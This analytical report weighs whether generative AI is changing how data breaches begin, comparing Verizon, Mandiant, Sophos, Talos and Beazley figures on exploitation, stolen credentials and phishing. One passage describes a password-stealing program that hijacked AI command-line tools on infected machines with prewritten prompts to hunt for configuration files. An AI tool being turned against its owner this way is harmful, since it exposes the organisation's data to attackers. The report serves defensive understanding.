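# Is AI changing the causes of real data breaches, or only the headlines?

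## What counts as the cause of a breach, and what would it mean for AI to change it?

A data breach happens when information that an organisation holds reaches someone with no right to it. The people responsible are usually criminals outside the organisation who want money. They mostly take internal email, plans and reports, and less often passwords and personal details. Several security firms publish yearly studies of how breaches happen. The best known, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), is the nineteenth in its series and covers more than 22,000 breaches. Since generative AI (software that writes text and program code on request) came into wide use, these firms have also had to consider whether it changes how attackers get in. The answer depends on what counts as a cause and what kind of change is meant.

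Verizon defines an incident as any event in which someone sees or alters information without permission, or the people who need it cannot get at it. A breach is an incident in which investigators have confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person. Of the 525 cases of lost and stolen equipment or documents in the latest collection, only 88 count as breaches, perhaps because the owners often could not establish whether anyone had read the contents.

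### One breach, several causes

In an invented example, a wholesaler of plumbing parts has 300 staff. In February, a bookkeeper's home laptop is infected with an infostealer, a malicious program that collects saved passwords and login tokens (the small files that keep a user signed in). One of the stolen passwords is for the company's remote-access service, which requires only a password. A criminal buys that password in April, logs in, and reaches a file server with a software flaw. The software's maker had published a fix the previous autumn, but nobody at the wholesaler had installed it. The criminal uses the flaw to gain an administrator's powers and, by the weekend, has copied the customer database and the payroll to a machine abroad.

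The criminal needed the password to get in and the flaw to get beyond the bookkeeper's access. The password would have been nearly useless if the service had also required a code from the bookkeeper's phone (multifactor authentication). The password, the flaw and the lack of multifactor authentication were all necessary to the breach, so any of them could fairly be called "the" cause.

Breach reports mostly count the initial access vector, the first means by which an attacker got into the victim's systems. In this case it is credential abuse, which means using stolen or guessed passwords, keys or login tokens to get in or move further in. Exploitation means getting in by using a software flaw. The wholesaler's flaw came into play later, so it would not appear in a table of initial access vectors, but a table of everything the attackers did would list both. Credential abuse is the first way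 in for 13% of the breaches that Verizon examined for this purpose, and it occurs at some point in 39% of them. Open Risk Manual's *Threat Action*, a reference page on the vocabulary Verizon uses to record incidents, defines actions as whatever attackers did to "cause or contribute to" an incident, and notes that most incidents involve several. Percentages in a table of all actions can therefore add up to well over 100.

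The recorded first way in is only the earliest one that investigators can establish. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a study of one security firm's casework, found firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and in some cases for 24 hours. If the wholesaler's remote-access logs were gone by the time anyone looked, the earliest visible step would be the attack on the server, and the breach would be classed as exploitation instead of credential abuse.

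Firms also categorize causes differently. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, has a category for stolen credentials, which typically covers cases where the first trace of the attacker is a valid login. But if another gang had already broken in and passed on its access, the case would go under "prior compromise". Sophos separates how attackers got in from the root cause, meaning why the attempt worked, but its root causes are still things like compromised credentials and exploitation. It puts the missing phone code, which the wholesaler could have fixed most easily, in a separate list of findings, where it is the most common at 59% of cases.

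### Deception, flaws and the KEV list

Many breaches begin with deception. Phishing is a deceptive message sent in the hope that the recipient clicks, logs in or installs something. In pretexting, the attacker holds a live conversation and talks a person into an action, such as persuading an IT help desk to reset a password. Voice phishing is pretexting by telephone. Pretexting overlaps with credential abuse, because a caller who obtains a password will go on to use it. This year Verizon added pretexting to its list of ways attackers first get in, which reduced credential abuse to 13% from the 16% it would otherwise have been. That part of the fall came from the new category rather than a change in what attackers did.

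Whether a software flaw counts as known or as a zero-day depends on when attackers use it. A known flaw, like the wholesaler's, was already public when the attacker used it, usually with a fix available. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before its maker has published a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a yearly count for Google, uses much the same definition. Time to exploit is the time between a flaw's disclosure or fix and its first known use. It is negative when the use comes first, so a fix on 10 March and a first known attack on 4 March give a figure of minus six days.

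The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw: an identifier in the public register of flaws, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as use, even against a decoy machine, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone suffered a breach. Demonstration code and scanning for the flaw don't count. The list includes flaws that began as zero-days, because "known" refers to the exploitation. CISA's *BOD 22-01* requires federal civilian agencies to fix listed flaws, on the reasoning that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws in a study of data going back to 2019.

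### Where the evidence comes from

Verizon pools anonymised records from almost a hundred contributors, including incident responders, police forces and insurers. Mandiant and Sophos report only on their own investigations. Mandiant's took more than 500,000 hours, and Sophos's covered 661 cases, 84% of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Lists of exploited flaws show which flaws attackers used, but not how many victims each one had. Insurance claims also show what breaches cost, and Verizon has a separate study based on them. Surveys record what organisations believe happened to them.

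AI companies hold a different kind of record, which covers the users they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Verizon data on 793 people or groups against whom it took action for malicious use between March 2025 and February 2026. Such data show what attackers asked the AI to do, but rarely whether a breach followed. An incident responder's case file describes the breach, but rarely includes what the attacker asked an AI to do.

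Each figure also covers only incidents that happened within a set reporting window. For Verizon and Sophos, the window ran from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, and for Mandiant it was the calendar year 2025. All three windows ended before the much stronger AI models of spring 2026 appeared.

### Four claims

Someone who says that AI is changing breaches may mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them can count against another.

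The claim that AI changes the mix of causes is the easiest to check against the yearly reports. If AI mainly helps attackers find and use flaws, exploitation's share of first ways in should rise. If it mainly helps them deceive people, the shares of phishing and pretexting should rise. The shift should appear in several firms' figures, begin after attackers had the AI tools, and outlast any single campaign. A shift alone proves little, because one bad flaw in a popular product can produce it. Sophos could confirm which flaw attackers had used in 52 cases, and 35 of those involved a single SonicWall firewall flaw.

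Others mean that AI brings new kinds of attack. If so, investigators should be finding methods that fit none of their categories and that standard defences miss. An attack can rely heavily on AI without using a new method. In an AI-assisted attack, people use AI for some of the work, such as polishing an email or repairing a script. In an AI-run attack, an AI agent (a program that takes a series of actions on its own) carries out most steps under human direction. An AI-run attack on the wholesaler, for example, could use the same stolen password and the same unpatched server. Verizon concluded from Anthropic's data that AI was mainly automating and scaling techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

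That conclusion amounts to a different claim, that AI makes old attacks faster and more numerous. If so, one would expect more breaches, shorter times to exploit, less time between entry and theft, and less skilled people doing what used to take experts. But these times need careful interpretation. Dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its detection, shrinks when attackers hurry and also when defenders improve, and Sophos credits both for its median of three days. Attacks can also speed up without AI. Mandiant measures the time between one gang breaking in and another taking over, and the median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant explains that the first gang now often delivers its partner's malware automatically, which takes a business arrangement and ordinary scripting.

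The remaining claim is that the victim's own AI has become a way in. When an organisation gives chatbots, coding assistants and agents access to its files and accounts, attackers have more to trick or hijack. If the claim is right, case files should contain intrusions that came through an AI system, and organisations without such systems should be safe from that route. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its findings (Kutscher, 2026), describes a borderline case in which a password-stealing program checked infected machines for AI command-line tools and used them, with prewritten prompts, to search for configuration files. The attacker was already inside by then, so a table of how attackers first got in would not show this use of AI.

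### Shares and counts

Most headline figures are shares, and a share can stay the same while the number of breaches rises sharply. The table below uses invented numbers for a country that has 100 breaches in one year. The middle column shows the next year if AI lets every kind of attacker do twice as much, which brings the total to 200. The right-hand column shows the next year if AI trebles exploitation and affects nothing else.

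| First way in | Before | Every method doubles | Only exploitation trebles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 25 (25%) | 50 (25%) | 75 (50%) |
| Credential abuse | 30 (30%) | 60 (30%) | 30 (20%) |
| Phishing and pretexting | 30 (30%) | 60 (30%) | 30 (20%) |
| Other | 15 (15%) | 30 (15%) | 15 (10%) |
| All breaches | 100 | 200 | 150 |

If breaches by every method double, each method's percentage stays the same, so someone reading a report that gives only percentages could conclude that AI had done nothing, even though the number of breaches had doubled. If only breaches by exploitation triple, credential abuse's share falls by a third, even though the number of credential abuse breaches hasn't changed.

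Real counts show the same pattern. Charrier and colleagues recorded 36 zero-days in business technology in 2024 and 43 in 2025, a rise of about a fifth, but business technology's share of all recorded zero-days rose only from 46% to 48%. Zero-days in products for individual users also rose, from 42 to 47, while their share fell.

A complete count of breaches would settle the question of scale, but nobody has one. Verizon examined a record number of breaches this year, but it had also taken on more contributors and collected more data in bulk, so its total cannot be taken as the worldwide total. A case enters its data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed, and the record reached a contributor. The breach figures would therefore not change if AI had doubled the number of failed attacks, and a share of breaches does not measure an organisation's chance of suffering one.

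### Would it have happened without AI?

AI counts as a cause of a breach only if the breach would not have happened without it. Suppose the wholesaler's intruder had asked a chatbot for the script that copied the database. Free tools do the same job, so the theft would have happened anyway. Now suppose there was no ready-made way to exploit the server's flaw, the intruder lacked the skill to write one, and an AI model produced it overnight. Without AI, the wholesaler would have kept its data, at least until a more skilled attacker came along, unless someone installed the fix first.

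AI's effect is harder to identify when it lets criminals attack more companies. A criminal might work through ten companies a month by hand and twenty with AI, with the wholesaler fourteenth on the list. An investigator would correctly find nothing in the break-in that a person could not have done, but without AI the criminal would not have reached the wholesaler that month. All the extra breaches in the step from 100 to 200 might be of this sort. Reading case files one at a time will therefore tend to understate AI's effect on the number of breaches.

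This affects how to read the responders' conclusions. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. His caseload gives that judgement considerable weight on how individual break-ins worked, but less on whether AI increased their number. A login page that asks only for a password is a human failure, but it does no harm until an attacker has time to try it, and AI could give attackers that time.

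## What do several years of breach reports show about how attackers get in?

If AI has changed how attackers get in, the change should stand out from trends that were already under way. Each edition of Verizon's breach report covers a year ending on 31 October, and the earliest year in the table below ended about a year before generative AI came into wide use. The percentages are shares of the breaches with a known first way in, excluding employees' mistakes and insiders' abuse of their own access.

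| Edition | Reporting window | Credential abuse | Phishing | Exploitation | Pretexting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nov 2020 – Oct 2021 | close to 2023 edition | close to 2023 edition | close to 2023 edition | not listed |
| 2023 | Nov 2021 – Oct 2022 | 49% | 12% | 5% | not listed |
| 2024 | Nov 2022 – Oct 2023 | 38%, later revised to 31% | about 15% | 14% | not listed |
| 2025 | Nov 2023 – Oct 2024 | 22% | about 15% | 20% | not listed |
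| 2026 | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | 13% (16% on the old list) | 16% | 31% | 6% |

Verizon's *VISN Forum 2024 April Incident Insights* (2024), a set of slides, gives the 2023 figures and describes them as "very much in line" with the year before. The 14% for exploitation in the 2024 edition comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *DBIR* (2024). It is consistent with Verizon's own statement that the share grew by 180%, since a 180% increase from 5% gives 14%.

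The reported figures, taken at face value, show credential abuse falling from about half of breaches to about an eighth in three years, while vulnerability exploitation rose from one in twenty to nearly one in three. Phishing rose four percentage points.

Exploitation rose a year later than Verizon had expected. Its analysts thought that Log4j, a flaw in a component used in many programs, would push up the 2023 figure, but the figure stayed at 5%. It jumped in Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), and the product most responsible was MOVEit, a much less famous file-transfer program in which criminals had found a zero-day.

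### Two changes of definition

Verizon changed its method twice in these years, and both changes lowered the figure for credential abuse.

Until 2025, Verizon could count a complicated breach under more than one way in. Its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) made the categories mutually exclusive and recalculated the previous year's figures on the same basis. This lowered the 2024 edition's figure for credential abuse from 38% to 31% and left the figures for exploitation and phishing unchanged. The 2025 figure for credential abuse was 22%, a fall of nine percentage points from the recalculated figure and sixteen from the one first published.

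Credential abuse fell another nine points in the 2026 edition, from 22% to 13%, but the new pretexting category accounts for three of them. Pretexting stands at 6%, so about three of its points must have come from elsewhere, presumably from breaches that the old list had put under phishing or no listed heading.

After both corrections, credential abuse fell from 31% to 22% to 16%, roughly halving in two years, while exploitation more than doubled. There is still a shift, but it is smaller than the headlines suggest.

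Whether exploitation has "overtaken" stolen passwords depends partly on how finely the other causes are divided. Phishing and credential abuse are often two stages of the same break-in, because many phishing messages are meant to collect a password. Verizon's analysts pointed out in 2025 that responders sometimes cannot find where a stolen password came from, so a phishing message that nobody noticed is counted as credential abuse. Exploitation is the largest single category in the latest edition, at 31%, but phishing and credential abuse together make up 32% on the old list (16% each), or 35% with pretexting included.

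The gap has closed quickly, though. In the 2025 edition, phishing and credential abuse came to about 37%, against 20% for exploitation.

Credential abuse is still the most common method when every stage of a breach is counted, not only the start, at 39%. So in roughly a quarter of breaches, attackers got in some other way and used a password or token later. The 31% is therefore not a good reason for an organisation to stop worrying about passwords.

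### A changing pool of cases

Changes in what Verizon collects are harder to correct for. In 2025 it chose to use only a sample of the ransomware cases available to it, in which gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. These cases are easy to gather because the gangs publish their victims' names, and Verizon worried that they would swamp the rest of its data. The extra bulk data in the 2026 edition came from large extortion and espionage campaigns that had become public. In such campaigns, one gang often uses one software flaw against hundreds of organisations, so some of the rise from 20% to 31% may reflect what Verizon gathered rather than a change in how attackers get in.

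Something similar may have happened a year earlier. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2025) puts breaches motivated by espionage at 17% of the total, and attributes part of their growth to changes in who contributed data. Spies got in by exploiting software flaws 70% of the time. Seventy per cent of 17% is about 12%, so spies may account for more than half of the 20% of breaches that began with exploitation that year. This estimate is rough because the two percentages have slightly different bases, but it shows how much a few new contributors with espionage cases could move the overall exploitation figure.

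A method's share of breaches can fall while its count rises, because the pool of breaches has also grown. Verizon's 2025 chart of how attackers first got in covered 9,891 breaches, and the 2026 chart covered 19,905. Multiplying those totals by each method's share gives about 2,000 breaches by exploitation in the 2025 report and 6,200 in the 2026 one, compared with about 2,200 and 2,600 by credential abuse. The share for credential abuse fell by nine percentage points while its count rose by nearly a fifth, though Verizon's wider data collection inflates the later counts.

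### Mandiant's record

Mandiant's investigations show no such reversal, because exploits have been the most common way in for six consecutive years. They accounted for 32% of intrusions in 2025. In 2022, email phishing made up 22% of Mandiant's cases and exploits were already ahead of it, so exploits must have accounted for more than 22%. Verizon put exploitation at 5% for a period offset by only two months. In the latest reports, Verizon's figure has risen to within one percentage point of Mandiant's.

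In Mandiant's reports, the order below first place changed. Email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 17%, 14% and then 6% in 2025. Stolen credentials fell from 16% to 9% in the latest year. Voice phishing rose sharply to 11%, taking second place, and prior compromise (access that one gang took over from another) came third at 10%.

Mandiant also refined its categories over the period, so some of the drop in email phishing may be relabelling. Email and voice phishing together make up 17% for 2025, the same as email phishing alone in 2023. Attackers seem to have shifted from email to phone calls more than they have given up deception. The "prior compromise" category also includes break-ins that began with deception, because many of the gangs that sell on access get it through malicious advertisements or ClickFix, in which a fake error page persuades people to run the attacker's commands themselves.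 Among ransomware cases, prior compromise was the most common way in, at 30%, twice its share in 2024.

### Smaller organisations, different answers

Sophos found nearly the opposite over the same twelve months that Verizon's latest edition covers. Causes that Sophos calls identity-related, such as stolen, guessed or phished logins, account for 445 of its 661 cases (67%). Exploitation accounts for 106 (16%), its lowest level since 2021. Brute-force password guessing alone accounts for 103, almost as many as exploitation.

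The largest category in the identity total is the 278 cases (42%) in which investigators knew the attacker had used a valid login but could not establish how the attacker got it. Sophos identified phishing in only 42 cases (6%), though that share was more than double the previous year's. Phishing's true share could be anywhere from 6% to 48%, depending on how many of the unexplained logins came from phishing messages. Both extremes are implausible, but there is not enough evidence to narrow the range much.

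Sophos also surveyed victims directly for its *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), questioning 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Half blamed email, either malicious email (26%) or phishing (24%). Compromised credentials came next at 23%, followed by exploited flaws at 18%, down fourteen points. Exploited flaws had ranked first in this survey for the previous three years, but Verizon reported that same spring that they had moved into first place in its own data.

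| Source | Whose cases | Exploitation | Stolen or guessed logins | Phishing and pretexting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | pooled records, 19,905 breaches | 31% | 13% | 22% |
| Mandiant | its own investigations in 2025 | 32% | 9% | 17% |
| Sophos, case files | 661 cases, mostly smaller organisations | 16% | 58% | 6% |
| Sophos, survey | 2,158 ransomware victims | 18% | 29% | 50% |

Survey answers deserve less weight than case files on how attackers get in. An IT manager whose company was just hit by ransomware may never have learned how the attack began, and may easily believe it was a bad email. The two Sophos sources both put exploitation below a fifth and falling, and their agreement is harder to dismiss because one figure comes from investigators and the other from victims.

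### The quarterly figures for 2026

The yearly reports stop in 2025. For 2026 there are quarterly notes from individual responders, which are more recent and much less stable.

Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, publishes one such series. *IR trends Q3 2025* (2025) recorded exploitation in over 60% of Talos's cases between July and September 2025, up from less than 10% in the previous quarter. The rise came from a single wave of attacks, known as ToolShell, on Microsoft SharePoint servers that organisations ran themselves. The share was nearly 40% in the last quarter of 2025 (Cisco Talos, *IR trends Q4 2025*), then fell to 18% in early 2026, which Talos credited to emergency fixes and better detection (Help Net Security, *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools*, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it was back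 to a third (Johnson, *IR trends Q3 2026*, 2026).

Phishing's share of cases also fluctuated, from 35% in the first quarter of 2026 to over half in the second and slightly more than a third in the third. A few campaigns can cause swings like these when the caseload is modest. Someone who read only the summer 2025 report might conclude that attackers had gained a new ability to find flaws, and someone who read only the spring 2026 report might conclude the same about deceptive email.

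The denominators also change, even within one report. Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q2 2026* (2026) first attributes over half of all cases to phishing, but later gives the same figure for cases "where initial access could be determined". The difference matters especially in that quarter, because 42% of cases had inadequate logs and in several, investigators could not establish how the attacker got in.

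Beazley Security, an incident-response firm linked to the insurer Beazley, is closer to the claims side. In its *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), exploitation doubled from 14% to 28% of ransomware cases between the second and third quarters of 2026, while stolen credentials fell from 67% to 47%. Reported ransomware incidents rose by 38% over the same period. If the second quarter had 100 cases with a known way in and the third had 138, exploitation would have risen from 14 cases to about 39, and stolen credentials would have gone from 67 to about 65. On those assumptions, stolen credentials were used in about as many cases as before, and the growth came from other methods.

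The doubling looks less dramatic over a longer period. Infosecurity Magazine reported Beazley's figures for the third quarter of 2025 as 23% for exploitation and 48% for valid logins to remote-access services. Over twelve months, exploitation rose five points and stolen credentials hardly changed, though the categories may not match perfectly because the 2025 figure covers one kind of login. The spring of 2026, with its 67%, still looks like the unusual quarter.

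*Q3 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (paulsparrows, 2026) covers the same months and lists 588 incidents, with exploitation of internet-facing software the most common way in, at 30.4%. Three tallies for July to September 2026, drawn from different cases, now put exploitation at 28%, 30% and 33%. Verizon and Mandiant put it at 31% and 32% for 2025. The stronger AI models of spring 2026 have so far had no obvious effect on exploitation's share. They may have increased the number of attacks, which would fit the rise in ransomware that Beazley reported, but a single firm's caseload also grows when the firm signs up more clients.

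### Why the sources disagree

Chance explains very little of the gap between Verizon's 31% and Sophos's 16%, and the fact that neither sample is random matters far more. If both were random samples of all breaches, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points either way for Verizon and about three points for Sophos.

Each firm sees the attackers who target its customers. Mandiant reports many espionage cases, and the spies in Verizon's 2025 data overwhelmingly got in through software flaws. Sophos mostly serves small organisations, 56% of them with 250 employees or fewer. A criminal with a list of stolen passwords can try them against thousands of small firms with little effort, and Sophos found that many of those firms still do not ask for a second proof of identity.

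Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025), from a firm that advises ransomware victims, argues that big companies used to escape opportunistic gangs because they kept their software patched. As fewer victims paid, some gangs turned to these richer targets and to more personal methods, including bribing employees. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes one group, Silent Ransom, that phones staff at prominent law firms while posing as the IT help desk, and has recently added physical intrusion. How many of these attacks a security firm sees therefore depends on its clients, and one that works mainly for builders' merchants may see none.

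Definitions account for more of the difference, because Sophos's percentages are for root causes, while Verizon's and Mandiant's are for how attackers first got in. The SonicWall firewall attacks of 2025 probably illustrate this. They made up most of the Sophos cases with a confirmed flaw. In the same year, Beazley's responders found that the Akira gang was getting into SonicWall remote-access services with valid logins, by trying stolen passwords in bulk. Akira was also the most common ransomware brand in Sophos's case files. The two firms were probably seeing the same wave of attacks, and if so, Sophos classed as a software flaw what Beazley classed as a password problem.

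The reports also treat cases with no known cause differently. Verizon, Talos and Beazley calculate shares only from cases where they could establish how the attacker got in, while Sophos uses all its cases. Leaving out every Sophos case that fell under neither heading would raise exploitation's share only from 16% to 19%, so this difference explains only a small part of the gap to 31%.

Unknown causes distort breach statistics more when the missing cases differ from the rest. Mandiant's investigators found spies who had stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days, in organisations that kept logs for only 90 days. The logs of the break-in no longer existed, so investigators cannot count such a case toward the percentage for any known cause.

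### What holds in every dataset

Software flaws, stolen or guessed logins, and deception account for most of the known ways attackers get in. Together they make up 66% in Verizon's data, 58% in Mandiant's (68% with prior compromise, which usually began as one of them) and 83% in Sophos's. None of the three lists of entry methods has a category for AI. The one category Verizon added, pretexting, is a form of deception much older than computers.

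Exploitation accounted for between a sixth and a third of cases in every annual figure for 2025. It exceeded half only in Talos's data for one quarter, during one campaign.

Most of the evidence suggests that attackers are deceiving victims in real time more often. Mandiant recorded a surge in voice phishing, and Johnson describes numerous attackers in mid-2026 phoning victims, posing as the IT help desk, and talking them into granting remote access. But in Verizon's data, pretexting's overall share was roughly unchanged from the year before, although it had become a more common way into ransomware and extortion cases.

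Exploitation has displaced stolen passwords in Verizon's data, with the qualifications above, but not in every report. In Mandiant's data, exploitation had already led for years before 2025. In Sophos's, stolen and guessed logins lead by more than three to one, and the gap is widening. Beazley's ransomware cases still begin with stolen credentials more often than with anything else. A small firm that judged its own risk by Verizon's headline would therefore prepare for the wrong kind of attack.

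Email phishing has no common trend either. It is flat at Verizon, down by nearly three-quarters at Mandiant since 2022, up from a low base at Sophos, and the most common way in during the latest Talos quarter. Someone could cite one reputable firm's data to argue that AI-written email is taking over, or another's to argue that email phishing is dying out.

Exploitation was rising before AI models could do much of the work of finding or using a flaw. Verizon's figure for it had nearly tripled by October 2023, and Mandiant had ranked exploits as the most common way in since 2020. The trend therefore began with other causes, which AI may since have reinforced.

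## Why did exploitation of software flaws overtake stolen passwords?

The share of breaches in Verizon's data that began with exploitation rose from 20% to 31% in one year. The number that began with stolen passwords also grew, but far more slowly, so the question is why exploitation grew so fast.

AI is one possible reason, but there are three others: organisations could not keep up with fixing flaws, attackers ran large campaigns against a handful of products, and Verizon changed which breaches it collected. These reasons overlap and more than one may be true, but each would show up differently in the data.

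### AI

Verizon's reporting window closed on 31 October 2025, so the stronger AI models of spring 2026 did not contribute to the 31%. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the researchers blame slow patching more than AI. Tenable, a security company, supplied some of the data, and its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) treats AI mainly as a future threat.

The earlier editions also weaken the case for AI as the cause, because exploitation's share began rising when AI models were far weaker. The latest increase, of eleven points, is the biggest, but the share had already risen by nine points in the year to October 2023, so the latest increase could have happened without a new cause.

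AI may still have contributed. Weaker models were on sale throughout the window, and criminals were using them. Eight of the twelve months in Anthropic's records of malicious users fall inside Verizon's window. Verizon sorted 837 observations of AI-assisted ways of getting in, and 32% concerned exploitation. Its analysts think that attackers could already use AI coding tools to write an exploit (a program that makes use of a flaw), translate one into another programming language, or look for new flaws. AI might also help attackers exploit known flaws by speeding up the slow work of comparing software before and after a fix to find what was wrong.

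However, phishing made up 44% of the same observations, and its share of breaches stayed at 16%. If AI help turned directly into breaches, phishing should have gained at least as much as exploitation did. It is plausible that AI helps exploit writers more than phishers, because a clumsy email sometimes works and a faulty exploit usually doesn't, but these data can't confirm that. Verizon also notes that Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 users as high or critical risk. It would be surprising if such a group had produced thousands of extra break-ins, although Anthropic sees only the people who use its own models.

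Exploitation's share of Sophos's cases fell over the same twelve months, which is harder to reconcile with AI as the main cause. Most of the victims in those cases are small, but an AI coding tool costs a criminal the same whether the target is a bank or a dental practice. AI could have added a percentage point or two to Verizon's figure unnoticed, but there is no good evidence that it added more.

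### The repair backlog

Verizon's preferred explanation is that organisations have more flaws to repair than they can handle. Its evidence comes from software that scans machines at more than 13,000 organisations for flaws on CISA's KEV list. A flaw counts as fully repaired only when the organisation has fixed it on every affected machine.

| Flaws on the KEV list | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median number per organisation | 11 | 16 |
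| Fully repaired | 38% | 26% |
| Partly repaired | 50% | 58% |
| Not repaired at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to full repair | 32 days | 43 days |

The first two rows suggest that organisations didn't do less work in 2025. A typical organisation fully repaired about four flaws in each year (38% of 11 in 2024 and 26% of 16 in 2025). That left about seven not fully repaired in 2024 and about twelve in 2025. These estimates are rough because they multiply a median by an overall percentage.

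Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reaches the same view from a much larger dataset. Abbasi heads threat research at Qualys, which sells software for finding and repairing flaws and gave Verizon more than a billion repair records. Each record is one flaw on one machine, and the number of records rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025. In 2025, 35% of affected machines still had a flaw four weeks after CISA listed it, compared with 27% in 2024. About 47 million records were still open at the end of the period, and on current trends nobody will fix those flaws soon.

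The most useful repairs are those made before CISA lists a flaw. Organisations made 63.7 million of these in 2025, up 30% on 2024. But the total number of records rose by 78%, so early repairs fell from 16.6% of the total to 12.1%.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) puts the median time from detection to repair at nine days in both years. Verizon's figure of 43 days is longer because it measures how long a firm takes to repair every affected machine, while Qualys' figure covers individual repairs. For example, a firm that has 200 laptops with the same flaw might repair 190 of them within nine days but not find the last few until the seventh week.

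The nine-day figure also makes repairs look slightly faster than they were, because it leaves out the slowest records, those that organisations had not closed. These made up 3.6% of all records in 2024 and 8.9% in 2025. Qualys's median, counted from the date of CISA's listing, rose from 10 days to 13, so repair teams were not only busier but probably slightly slower.

Verizon's comparison of 32 days with 43 may be unsound. Verizon now presents the 32 days as last year's median for the whole KEV list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon's DBIR Reveals 34% Jump in Vulnerability Exploitation*, on the previous edition, instead gives it as the median for flaws in remote-access gateways and other devices at the edge of a network, and reports that organisations fully repaired 54% of those flaws. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* also ties the figure to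 those devices. If the two news reports are right, part of the apparent slowdown comes from comparing flaws that organisations hurry to fix with the whole list. The count of flaws and the share fully repaired are firmer evidence than this comparison.

#### Does the backlog track the breaches?

If slow repair drives exploitation, exploitation should rise in years when organisations fix flaws more slowly. The Qualys records go back far enough to check this against Verizon's figures. The last column gives exploitation's share in Verizon's reporting period ending in October of each year.

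| Year | Records of KEV flaws | Still open after 28 days | Number still open after 28 days | Breaches that began with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 45% | 31 million | 5% |
| 2023 | 120.8 million | 35% | 42 million | 14% |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 27% | 80 million | 20% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 35% | 184 million | 31% |

Changes in how quickly organisations repaired flaws don't match the rise in exploitation. Repairs got faster each year from 2022 to 2024, while exploitation's share of breaches quadrupled. Organisations had repaired the same percentage of flaws at 28 days in 2025 as in 2023, but exploitation's share was more than twice as high. Qualys warns that 2022 isn't quite comparable because the KEV list was new, but the mismatch remains without that year.

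The number of open records rose along with exploitation, which fits the view that attackers had more flaws to choose from. But with only four years of data, almost any two things that both grew would appear to match. Part of the growth also came from changes in measurement. Qualys says in the main part of its report that "broader organizational coverage" contributed to the growth, though it says in a later appendix that the number of organisations grew only modestly.

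This explanation is also partly circular. CISA adds a flaw to the list because attackers have used it, so when attackers use more flaws, the list gets longer and everyone's repair load goes up. Some of the increase from 11 flaws to 16 is therefore a result of more exploitation, not a cause of it. The increase in newly reported flaws doesn't have this problem. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026) cites a 263% increase in reports to the US national database between 2020 and 2025. Attackers never use most of those flaws, but repair teams still have to sort through them.

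Installing fixes promptly could not have stopped every attack either. Mandiant found that at least four groups had probably used a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP published a fix in April 2025. Six more groups used the flaw afterwards, and faster repair might have kept them out.

Slow repair of software flaws lets each new attack campaign claim more victims, but something else has to start the campaign. The speed of repair has barely changed in four years, so it can't explain a sudden rise in exploitation in one of those years. In every year on record, organisations fixed only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week after detection, however much they had spent on tools and staff. Verizon's analysts suggest that there may be a natural limit, a "speed of light", on how fast organisations can repair flaws. They may well be right, since testing, approval and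 scheduled downtime all take time.

### A few products, a great many victims

Attackers have turned towards systems that face the internet. The share of exploitation aimed at edge devices and virtual private networks (VPNs, which let staff connect from outside) rose from 3% to 22%. This often-quoted figure comes from the 2025 edition, though commentators sometimes cite it to explain the 2026 edition's results. Crouse (2025) reported it in April of that year in *Verizon's Data Breach Report Findings 'Underscore the Importance of a Multi-Layered Defense'*. The cases date from November 2023 to October 2024, so the figure can't describe the rise from 20% to 31%.

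Edge devices do help explain the earlier rise, between the 2024 and 2025 editions, when exploitation's share grew six points, from 14% to 20%. If edge devices were involved in 3% of the first share and 22% of the second, their contribution rose from about 0.4 points to 4.4, which is about four of the six points. This is only a rough estimate because the bases of these percentages don't match exactly.

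Verizon reports that network devices such as routers and firewalls were involved in 5% of the latest year's breaches where it knew what kind of system the attackers had hit, up from 1.5%. The earlier figure reflects Verizon's reclassification of some older cases to match. Even if all the additional breaches began with a software flaw, they would account for only about a third of the eleven-point rise in exploitation.

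Large business applications probably matter more than edge devices. According to DomainTools (2025), a contributor to the 2025 edition, web applications already accounted for 42% of exploited flaws, nearly twice the share of edge devices. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were all in internet-facing business servers: SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. These hold a company's financial records, operating data or internal documents, so an intruder who gets into one may not need to break into anything else.

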